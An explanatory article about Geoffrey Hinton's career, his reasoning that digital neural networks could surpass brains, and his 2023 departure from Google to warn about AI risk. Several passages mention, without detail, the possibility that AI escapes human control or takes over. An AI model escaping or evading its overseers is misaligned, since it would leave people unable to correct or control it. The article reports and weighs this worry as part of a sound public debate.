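# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google to speak on AI risk

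## Hinton's career and the AI debate of early 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, born in London in 1947, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after a decade there so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Since then he has spent much of his time telling journalists, audiences and officials that AI may escape human control. His warning carried weight because he had helped to build the technology.

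### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the results and sends on a number that depends on the total. The weights store what the network has learned, and the largest networks have many billions of them. As Hinton explained in December 2024 in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, engineers write ordinary code that specifies how the network should learn, but the structure of the finished system comes from the data. The people who train a network therefore cannot tell what it will do just by inspecting it.

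The hard part is deciding which weights to change. Suppose a network receives a photograph of a cat and its output for "cat" is 0.3, where the right answer is 1. Millions of weights may have had some share in that mistake. An engineer could nudge each one in turn and rerun the network to see whether the output improves, but that takes a separate run for every weight, which is hopeless at any useful size. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, gets all the answers in a single backward sweep. The procedure starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer back towards the input, how much the error $E$ would change if a given weight $w$ changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

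$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Over many examples and many steps, the errors fall.

During training, the units in the middle of the network, which are neither input nor output, also come to represent useful features of the task that no one specified in advance. This was the main point of *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). Simpler training methods, such as the one for the perceptron (an early neural network of the 1950s), could not produce new features in this way.

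Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of writing and predicts the next word, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. Nobody supplies a dictionary or a grammar. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Wright (2026) admits that, like most people in the field in the early 1980s, he assumed humans would have to build the link between words and meanings into the machine. Critics have called such models glorified autocomplete. Hinton responded in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile by Joshua Rothman, which Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard. He argued that a system can only become really good at predicting the next word if it understands the text, though researchers still argue about the word "understands".

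### Four decades on an unfashionable idea

Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, after earning a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge. Neural networks were then in disrepute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book in 1969 on the limits of perceptrons, and most computer scientists took it to mean that the whole approach was nonsense. Hinton says in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that the book did not go that far, "but that's how the community interpreted the book."

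Symbolic AI was the mainstream approach at the time. Its practitioners tried to write knowledge into a machine as explicit concepts and rules, and a large project called Cyc set out to enter common-sense facts by hand, along with all their exceptions (birds fly, but penguins don't). Hinton thought this was too rigid, since many animals learn to behave intelligently without any concepts that could be put into words. To him, the human brain proved that a network of neurons can learn complicated things. Few journals or departments agreed. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls that AI journals more or less refused papers on neural networks. Yann LeCun, later his postdoctoral researcher, told Communications of the ACM that he first came across Hinton through a paper written in coded language to get around the taboo.

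After struggling to find funding in Britain, Hinton moved to San Diego, then to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1982. In 1987 he moved to the University of Toronto, which remained his base except for three years in London. Wright, who interviewed him in 1983 for a small quarterly, remembers him as an obscure scientist with an unconventional research programme. In those years Hinton and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski devised the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the patterns in its data without being given the right answers.

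People most often credit Hinton for the 1986 backpropagation paper, and they often give him too much credit. He and his two co-authors did not originate the method. Control engineers understood it in the 1960s, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Seppo Linnainmaa described it in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, Paul Werbos had applied it to them by 1981, and at least one other researcher reinvented it in 1985. In 2020 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber attacked Hinton's Honda Prize citation for crediting him with this and other inventions that were not his. Hinton replied, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He wrote that David Rumelhart had come up with it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his co-authors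 had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He did claim that he had clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular.

Schmidhuber, Hinton's sharpest critic, barely differs from him on that narrower claim. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber had already written that the 1986 paper contributed significantly to making the method popular and that its experiments showed useful internal representations emerging. "Populariser" is therefore a fair description of Hinton.

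Psychologists stayed interested in backpropagation, but machine-learning researchers turned to rival techniques and "really lost interest" in it, Hinton said in a 2018 interview excerpted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). The neural networks of the day performed poorly. Sceptics also objected on theoretical grounds that training would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that are better than all nearby settings but still bad overall. Local minima do exist, but LeCun says that the ones bad enough to matter turned out to be rare, and that bigger networks suffered from them less. The field had lacked data and computing power. According to Hinton, once large datasets and faster processors arrived, neural networks went from a curiosity to a practical tool in something like a phase change.

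The public turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in identifying the objects in photographs. It beat every competitor by a wide margin. The three incorporated a company, DNNresearch, that same year, and Google bought it in March 2013. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, puts the price at $44 million, a figure absent from the announcement, University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Peter Norvig of Google later told MIT Technology Review that the company had courted Hinton by offering to let him run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Under the deal, Hinton would divide his time between the university and the company. According to the biography on his University of Toronto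 page, he worked half-time for Google until 2023, ending as a vice-president and engineering fellow. He spent those ten years at one of the few firms able to build AI at the largest scale.

In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Bengio ran the Mila institute in Montreal, and LeCun was by then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They received the award for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

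The press had begun to call Hinton the "godfather of AI" before that, and well before he gave any public warning. Bloomberg titled a 2018 video profile *Meet the Godfather of AI*. VentureBeat traces the nickname to his work on neural networks, and his students are probably part of the reason too. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and other former students and postdocs hold senior posts across the industry. The singular is a little unfair to his colleagues, since the Association for Computing Machinery called all three men "fathers" of the deep-learning revolution when it announced their award.

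### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks millions of people were using a technology that had been known mainly to specialists. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. As one measure of the improvement, Wright cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who tested the models on classic questions about what other people believe or feel. GPT-3 (2020) answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%, though no one had designed that ability into it.

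Commercial pressure rose at the same time. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google had done much of the underlying research but had been slower to release products. It now hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, which left two of the world's richest companies competing with systems whose behaviour neither could fully predict.

The best-known attempt to slow AI development was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and dated it 22 March. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to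 include all the key companies. If the companies would not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would work out shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. In the longer term, the letter asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

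The proposed pause targeted a handful of very large training runs. Ordinary AI research could go on, as could the use of products already on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the total computation in a training run could serve as a proxy for whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". As a precedent, it cited the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on safety rules.

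More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) covered it for Fortune on 29 March, and by 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures. Pranksters had added some false names to the early list, and the institute then removed them from the prominent signatories. The genuine signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the physicist John Hopfield, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton did not sign. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he thought China and others would carry on regardless. No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

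### Existential risk and present harms

Researchers who study the damage AI already does had a different complaint. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, was among those who argued that the letter drew attention away from real people's problems and toward science-fiction scenarios. However, the first item in the letter's footnotes is a paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru co-wrote.

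The dispute depends on a distinction between existential risk and present harms, which is also part of everything Hinton has argued since. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Present harms include biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The letter raises both, in questions about whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda and whether to build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans.

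The risks of AI differ in how people can study them. Hinton illustrates bias with a model that advises on parole and has learned from records in which white prisoners got parole and black prisoners did not. The model will reproduce that pattern, but an investigator can freeze its weights and measure how much it discriminates, which is harder with a human official who knows that someone is watching. Hinton infers that bias is a serious problem on which progress is fairly clearly possible, and he worries about it less than many of his colleagues do. Misinformation also left evidence that anyone could inspect. In the spring of 2023, fake pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread online, and the Republican National Committee published invented images of China invading Taiwan, as Prakash noted. There was no comparable evidence for a loss of human control, so the case for that danger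 had to rest on reasoning about systems that no one had yet built, and a mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

Hinton separates the short-term dangers on his list, in which people misuse AI they still control, from the longer-term danger that AI takes over. He expects AI to make it fairly easy to design viruses, so that a single deranged person could do enormous damage. This case falls awkwardly between the two categories because a human would be in control throughout, yet as many people could die as in some takeover scenarios.

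The institute replied to critics that the concerns do not exclude each other. On policy it had a point, because outside audits and liability rules would help against a discriminatory parole model as well as a dangerous future system. But a six-month halt on the largest training runs would have done little for anyone whom an existing model had already treated unfairly, so the critics were right that the main demand served one set of worries much more than the other.

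Hinton came late to worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It had always seemed to him "a long way off". When Communications of the ACM asked the three Turing laureates in 2019 about the dangers of their work, he named the misuse of autonomous weapons. He also planned to give part of his prize money to the humanities at Toronto because he thought science needed their guidance in politics.

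## Why he came to think digital minds could surpass human ones

Superintelligence had seemed far off to Hinton because he thought the brain was the better learning machine. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) quotes him as saying that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he believed "brains were better" and that his networks were feeble attempts to mimic them. On that view, improving a network meant making it more like a brain, and there was a long way to go. He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to The New York Times (2023). By May 2023 he was telling Lazarus that it might take 20 years, or five.

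The work that led him to reverse the ranking was, oddly, an attempt to make computers more like brains.

### The Forward-Forward algorithm

An ordinary computer stores a neural network's weights as numbers in memory, whereas in a brain the strength of a connection is a physical property of the connection itself. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, describes how Hinton spent his last few years at Google trying to build AI on analog chips that worked the way a brain does. The conductance of each connection (how easily current flows through it) would serve as its weight, and the physics of the circuit would do the multiplying and adding, using very little energy. Hinton hoped to cut power use from a megawatt to 30 watts, about what a brain uses.

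The difficulty was training such a chip. Backpropagation requires an exact description of how every unit responded on the way from input to output. Digital hardware provides one, because every chip computes the same result from the same numbers. Cheap analog components all differ slightly, and nobody knows exactly how each one behaves. Hinton also doubted that brains could use backpropagation. He told Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has money, that a brain watching something like a video can't keep stopping to send information backwards through its connections.

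In late 2022 he presented an alternative at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, in a paper called *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. His method replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on real data and one on "negative" data that looks plausible but is wrong. With handwritten digits, a real example might be an image of a 7 with the label 7, and a negative example the same image with the label 3.

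Each layer of the network has its own small task, which is to be very active for real data and less active for negative data. Hinton calls the measure of activity "goodness". In the simplest version it is the sum of the squared outputs $y_j$ of the units in the layer, and the layer's estimate of the probability that the data are real is

$$p(\text{real}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\Big)$$

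where $\theta$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts each layer's weights to raise this probability for real data and lower it for negative data. Before the outputs go on to the next layer, the program rescales them to a standard length. Otherwise the next layer could simply read off the total and would have nothing to learn. To classify a new image, the program runs it once with each possible label and picks the label with the highest goodness.

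All of this uses only quantities that the chip can measure inside the layer. No error signal has to travel backwards, so an engineer could put a component with unknown properties between two layers and still train the network. Hinton also liked that the two passes can happen at different times. He suggested that a brain could handle the negative data during sleep, which would fit Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison's old idea that people dream to unlearn things they should not believe.

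The results were modest. Analytics India Magazine reports a test error of 1.4% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which is about as good as backpropagation. The method's performance was also comparable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both tests are easy by current standards, and success on them is little evidence of how the method would perform in a network with a trillion weights. At the time Hinton thought the method might one day replace backpropagation, according to TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). A year later he was less hopeful, writing in the abstract for a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

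### Mortal computation

If a network learns to exploit the quirks of one chip, its weights are useless on any other. Hinton's 2022 paper introduced the term "mortal computation" for computing in which what the system learns is tied to one piece of hardware and dies with it. He calls conventional computing "immortal" because the same program or weights will run on any machine that executes the same instructions. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) points out that mortal computation has so far been defined only negatively, as any computation that is not immortal. That definition is imprecise by philosophical standards, but it is enough for the comparison Hinton wanted to make.

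His example was a toaster with the abilities of GPT-3. It would cost a few dollars, run on a few watts and know very little at first. Over time it would learn that a cold slice of two-week-old sourdough toasts quickly. But a manufacturer could not train one toaster and copy what it learned into the others. He told Radical Ventures that each would have to learn from its own examples, like "a billion toddlers".

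An old mortal computer can pass its knowledge to a new one only by teaching it to give the same outputs. Hinton knew this process well from his work on distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another. The teaching network supplies its best answer along with the probabilities it gives to other answers. He compared this to an art teacher telling a student that a painting is a Titian, but an odd one with a good deal of Raphael in it, which teaches the student more than the name alone. Teaching of this kind is still slow compared with copying a file.

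In late 2022 Hinton presented mortality as worth accepting in exchange for low power consumption. Explaining what would be lost meant listing what digital computers can do with knowledge that brains cannot. He had most of that list by January 2023, when he recorded the interview in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. There he described 10,000 copies of a network sharing a trillion weights and agreed that it was as if the computers were telepathic. But when the interviewer asked what worried him, he named autonomous weapons. He expected some kind of symbiosis between people and AI, and he would not predict more than about five years ahead. He was already using the main premise of his later warning in public, but he had not yet publicly drawn the conclusion.

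The performance of actual systems seems to have persuaded him, though accounts differ on which one. He told Lazarus that PaLM, a large language model at Google, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. Rothman describes a joke Hinton made up, "Fox News is an oxy moron", which ChatGPT explained correctly, and once Hinton pointed out the space, it also explained the pun on the drug OxyContin. Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, dates the "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4. These accounts are compatible if the change took some months. The chatbots undermined his belief that digital networks were poor learners, and the comparison with mortal computers gave him a reason why they might be very good ones. On 25 May 2023 he gave a public lecture in Cambridge on the comparison, titled "Two Paths to Intelligence" (CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reprints the summary), and he has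 repeated the argument in much the same words ever since.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Digital intelligence is Hinton's term for a mind whose weights can be copied exactly onto other hardware. Suppose an engineer loads the same weights $w$ onto $N$ computers and gives each one different data to study. Computer $i$ uses backpropagation to work out the change $\Delta w_i$ that its own data call for. The computers then average their changes, and every copy applies the average:

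$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta w_i$$

Afterwards the copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process. If all the batches of data are the same size and the training rule is the simple one from the previous section, the averaged change is exactly the change a single network would have made after training on all $N$ batches together. Each copy therefore benefits from data it has never received. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

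This part of the argument describes how companies already train large models. They split the data among many processors and combine the resulting changes, so a single model can get through more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Hinton told Lazarus that a doctor is lucky to have seen one earlier case of a rare disease, whereas a digital doctor could have seen 100 million patients, including dozens with that disease.

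The weights also outlive the hardware. If every computer running a model were destroyed, anyone with a copy of the weights could run it again on new machines. "So we’ve got immortality, but it’s not for us," Hinton said at a May 2023 conference covered in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

Brains can do none of this, because no neuron in one person's head has an exact counterpart in another's. One brain's connection strengths would be useless in the other. For the same reason, Hinton thinks uploading a mind to a computer is nonsense. Besides the connection strengths, one would need the wiring, the transmission delays, and the way each neuron responds, including how that response varies with its recent activity and the chemistry of the blood around it. People have to put what they know into sentences and hope the listener's brain adjusts suitably.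 Most of what someone knows dies with them because they never taught it or wrote it down.

Hinton's description of instant sharing fits training better than everyday use. The chatbots he was describing did not change their weights while they talked to users, so a method that one copy found in a conversation did not reach the others unless the company later used that conversation as training data. Copies also have to combine their changes often, because if they learn separately for too long, their weights drift apart, and the average of two good networks can be a bad one. Identical copies share the same blind spots. Hinton sees an advantage for biology here, according to Rothman, because brains need so little energy that the world can support billions of them, all different.

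### The arithmetic of sharing

Hinton often puts numbers on the comparison. In a June 2025 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people who talk to each other are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. Two copies of a network can average a trillion weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, a common format, one full exchange moves

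$$10^{12} \times 16 = 1.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits}$$

At 10 bits a second, conveying $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits by speech would take about 50,000 years of nonstop talking. A link that carries a trillion bits a second would take 16 seconds. Hinton said that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information, though on his own figures the ratio is at least 100 billion.

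However, counting raw bits overstates how much knowledge networks share. In any one exchange, most weights barely change, and some of the change is noise. Many of the changes also overlap, since one newly learned fact may slightly alter millions of weights. Sentences convey more than their length suggests because they draw on what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole plan for the day. Hinton makes a related point about how people learn from words. In his example, "fish and chips" teaches a listener almost nothing, while "fish and cucumber" makes them wonder why. A speaker can also reach a full lecture hall, and an author can reach readers for centuries.

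The 50,000 years should not be taken literally, but the machines would still have the advantage if only one bit in a million of the exchange were useful knowledge. Conveying that much by speech would take more than 18 days of non-stop talking, while the machines transfer it in seconds.

### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

The second part of Hinton's case is about how well a network uses its connections. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion of them. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put the figure for the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, yet said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He has since raised this to thousands of times, though neither number is a measurement. He reasoned that if a network with a hundredth of the connections holds far more knowledge,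 then perhaps backpropagation is a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

The comparison is suggestive but rough. A synapse is a complicated living structure and may do more than a single weight. The brain also uses its connections to see, balance, walk and recognise faces, abilities that a test of general knowledge doesn't measure.

Another problem is that the two systems face opposite tasks. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, or about 40,000 brain connections for every second. A large language model has relatively few connections and trains on trillions of words. The brain's learning procedure may be very good at learning a lot from a little experience, and backpropagation very good at fitting a huge amount of data into few connections. If so, neither is simply the better algorithm. Hinton's evidence supports the claim about backpropagation.

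Hinton thinks that squeezing a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections pushes a network to find analogies. His favourite example is a question he put to GPT-4 before it could search the web: why is a compost heap like an atom bomb? Most people have no idea. GPT-4 replied that the time and energy scales were very different, but that a compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter and an atom bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more neutrons. Both are chain reactions. Hinton argues that a network short of connections doesn't have room to store every such process separately, and that it takes less space to store the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how the examples differ. The analogies found in training probably include some that no person has noticed, and since he thinks much of creativity consists of seeing strange analogies, he expects AI to become more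 creative than people.

The general principle is sound, since finding what things have in common is a standard way to compress them. The anecdote is weaker evidence because nobody checked whether GPT-4 worked out the analogy when Hinton asked or whether its training data contained a similar comparison.

*The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Hinton's delight that an AI had just settled one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. This is a better example because mathematicians can check the result and the training data could not have contained the answer.

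### How well the argument stands up

People still learn from far less data than machines do. LeCun told Rothman in 2023 that any teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with hardly any supervision. Self-driving cars at the time relied on maps of whole cities, hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

In Hamilton's account, Hinton answers that critics are comparing an untrained network with a grown person. A teenager learning to drive has already spent some 16 years learning to see and move. Once trained, a model like GPT-4 can also pick up something new very quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs an experimental finding faster than a school student does. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a language model trains on vastly more text than any physicist ever reads, so the brain is still much more efficient over the whole course of learning.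 Driverless taxis were in regular service by 2026, but no company had trained them in 20 hours. The objection weakens Hinton's conclusion less than it first appears to, because a learner that can pool the experience of thousands of copies doesn't need to be efficient, provided that there is enough data for the copies to study.

That proviso matters because the supply of human writing is limited. In 2025 Hinton conceded that training on human data might somehow stop AI from becoming much smarter than humans, and that superintelligence could be 50 years away, although his guess was 10 to 20. By May 2026 he was more confident that models could improve without much more data. He compared them to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated the moves of human experts and became far stronger once it generated its own games. In his view, a language model could do something similar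 with its beliefs. If it reasons from some of them to a conclusion that contradicts another, something has to change, and the model can learn from that without any new text. He said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the same.

This should work well in mathematics, where a program can check each step of a proof. It is less clear whether it would work in other fields. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one. Beliefs can also be consistent and still false, so finding out whether a drug works, for example, requires trying it on patients.

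LeCun's deeper disagreement is about language models. He denies that they lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what a cat knows about jumping onto a shelf. He does not doubt neural networks in general, and he told Rothman that physical intuition would be the big challenge of the next decade. So he and Hinton differ mainly about how to reach human-level intelligence. Hinton's argument about copying does not depend on language. If LeCun built a robot that learned about the world through its cameras, a thousand such robots could average their weights too.

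Events since 2023, including the Erdős result, have weakened the view that language models would soon stall, but they have not refuted LeCun's narrower claim about text. The strongest models of 2026 also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and they are still less impressive with physical objects than with proofs.

In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston draw the opposite lesson. They argue that general AI may need mortal computation, because intelligent behaviour is closely tied to staying alive in an environment that could end one's existence. A system whose weights are safely stored faces no such risk. Their claim that mortality may be necessary has looked weaker since immortal software began to do original mathematics.

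When Hinton said in 2026 that AI companies were creating beings, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the words of real beings, and that nobody can infer experience from humanlike output. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That seems mistaken, because the case for digital superiority concerns how much a system can learn, not whether it feels anything.

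The argument also leaves open what goals a digital intelligence would have. Averaging weights spreads whatever the copies have learned, whether useful, harmless or dangerous, but doesn't determine their goals. LeCun told Rothman that a desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Hinton also separates the two in his MIT abstract, where he first argues that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people and only then considers what would happen if one of them wanted control. He needs a further argument, about subgoals, to connect ability to danger.

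AI's abilities in 2026 support Hinton's conclusion more directly than they support his explanation for it. Models have improved enormously since he changed his mind, but they also have far more computing power and better training methods, and nobody has measured how much of the progress came from the ability to share weights. When several copies of a model work together on a task, they usually coordinate by writing messages to each other, which they do much faster than people can but still in sentences.

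## How and why he left Google

Hinton began to say some of this in public while he was still a Google vice-president, working half-time. On 1 March 2023 Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed him at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to a programme note on the Lifeboat Foundation's website (2023). CBS (2023) broadcast the conversation on 25 March. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. He added that computers might soon come up with their own ideas for improving themselves, and that people would have to think hard about how to control that. He also called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, as The Peak's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ has some regrets* reported.

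### From notice to news

It is uncertain when Hinton gave notice, because the published accounts all cite one article in The New York Times and no other source. The newspaper reported on Monday 1 May that he had told Google of his decision "last month". SiliconANGLE (2023) repeated this the same day, and Android Authority (2023) took it to mean April. However, Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates his notice to March, and Android Central's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed* dates it to "a month ago", or around 1 April. April is the natural reading, since newspapers count from the day of publication, but March is possible if the reporter wrote the sentence in late April and nobody updated it.

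The later dates are more certain. On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. According to TechYes, neither man disclosed what they discussed. CNN reported that Hinton left that week, so he had been gone a few days when the news became public. Prakash and others date his departure to May.

The Times interview must also have taken place before 1 May, or early that day at the latest. Lazarus, who interviewed Hinton for The Spectator, arrived at his house in north London ten minutes after the newspaper broke the story. The Times article said that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Readers could easily conclude that he had quit to criticise them, and Hinton objected on Twitter the same day. Hypebeast's *“Godfather of AI” Resigns From Role At Google* reprints the tweet, in which he wrote that the reporter,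 Cade Metz, "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". Hinton said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

Google replied politely and in general terms. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked him for a decade of contributions. In the fuller text that Prakash obtained, Dean added that Google had been one of the first companies to publish AI principles and was still learning about emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". He did not address the warning that AI might escape human control. *Heed the warning signs*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Google confirmed Hinton had retired after ten years leading its Toronto research team.

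Hinton explained his decision publicly over the next two days. On Tuesday he appeared on CNN with Jake Tapper. By then he had also told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. On Wednesday 3 May he told the audience at EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference, that he was "sounding the alarm", as Brown reported, but he had no simple solution. He also said that week that an academic colleague had persuaded him to speak out, according to a Financial Times profile that ran in The Irish Times as *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023).

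### His stated reasons

Hinton told Lazarus on 1 May that his reasons were "complicated". The first he gave was that, at 75, he was finding technical work harder because it requires remembering many fine details. He also wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. Finally, he was aware of censoring himself. He said anyone who works for an organisation does this to some extent, even if it never tells them what to say.

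Hinton's change of mind about digital intelligence explains why self-censorship had started to matter. He had talked about the dangers of AI for years as a Google employee. In a 2021 commencement address at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN quoted, he said that lethal autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, a prospect he still considered very distant. A speech like that did not threaten Google's business. By 2023 he was worried about large language models, which Google was hurrying to sell. Nikkei quotes him as saying that he raised both his retirement at 75 and his fear of an existential threat with his boss.

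He ranked his reasons more definitely in June 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He said the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, adding, "I've done a very bad job of that" (The Singju Post, 2025). He was making many more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. His wish to talk freely affected only the precise timing, since he wanted to leave the company before the MIT Technology Review conference.

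The host, Steven Bartlett, then asked whether he could have talked about safety while at Google. Hinton said he could have. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked on it. He left anyway, because saying things that might damage his employer felt wrong to him, "even if you could get away with it."

So Hinton's restraint was self-imposed. The offer is known only from his account, but he had little reason to invent it, since a story in which Google had silenced him would have been more dramatic. The offer is also consistent with Google keeping him on as a vice-president after he discussed human extinction in the CBS interview.

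People who knew Hinton were not surprised that he resigned. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work with the US military. Hinton also objected to the work, but instead of signing he spoke privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who said he was a bit upset about it too. According to the Financial Times profile, Hinton never aired grievances about an employer in public, as a matter of principle. Yoshua Bengio, who had seen the resignation coming, said that Hinton "could have stayed at Google and spoken out" but was too loyal to do it. Bengio also recalled that Hinton had left an earlier job, at Carnegie Mellon, for Canada in 1987 partly because much of his funding came from the US military.

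He could also afford to leave. He said on the podcast that he had joined Google for the money. He has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars so that his son would never end up on the street. An academic salary would not provide that, and neither did the online course he taught hoping to make a lot of money. So he and his two students auctioned their company, with Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind among the bidders. Ten years later his children had enough money. He told Bartlett that many people still in the industry share his worries, but that he can speak more freely because he is old and unemployed.

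Age may have become the main reason only in hindsight. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. He said he timed his exit so that he could speak freely to The New York Times on 1 May, whereas six months earlier he had named the conference as the occasion. The two events were two days apart, so the difference matters little. His claim that he had long planned to retire at 75 is harder to assess because it relies on his memory. His tweet of 1 May 2023 mentioned only the dangers of AI, not his age.

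Still, when he spoke to Lazarus that same day, he gave his age as his first reason, and the dates fit a planned retirement. He had turned 75 a few months earlier, and Google had bought his company almost exactly ten years before. Most likely, he would have left around then anyway, and his fears about AI determined the exact week and how publicly he did it.

### What leaving changed

Hinton's departure made news of an opinion he had already given CBS in March, that AI might wipe out humanity. It also removed an obvious reason to discount what he said about Google. In the March interview he had said that Google would be a lot more careful than Microsoft with AI products, which viewers could attribute to his job. He continued to defend the company after 1 May, when his salary no longer depended on it.

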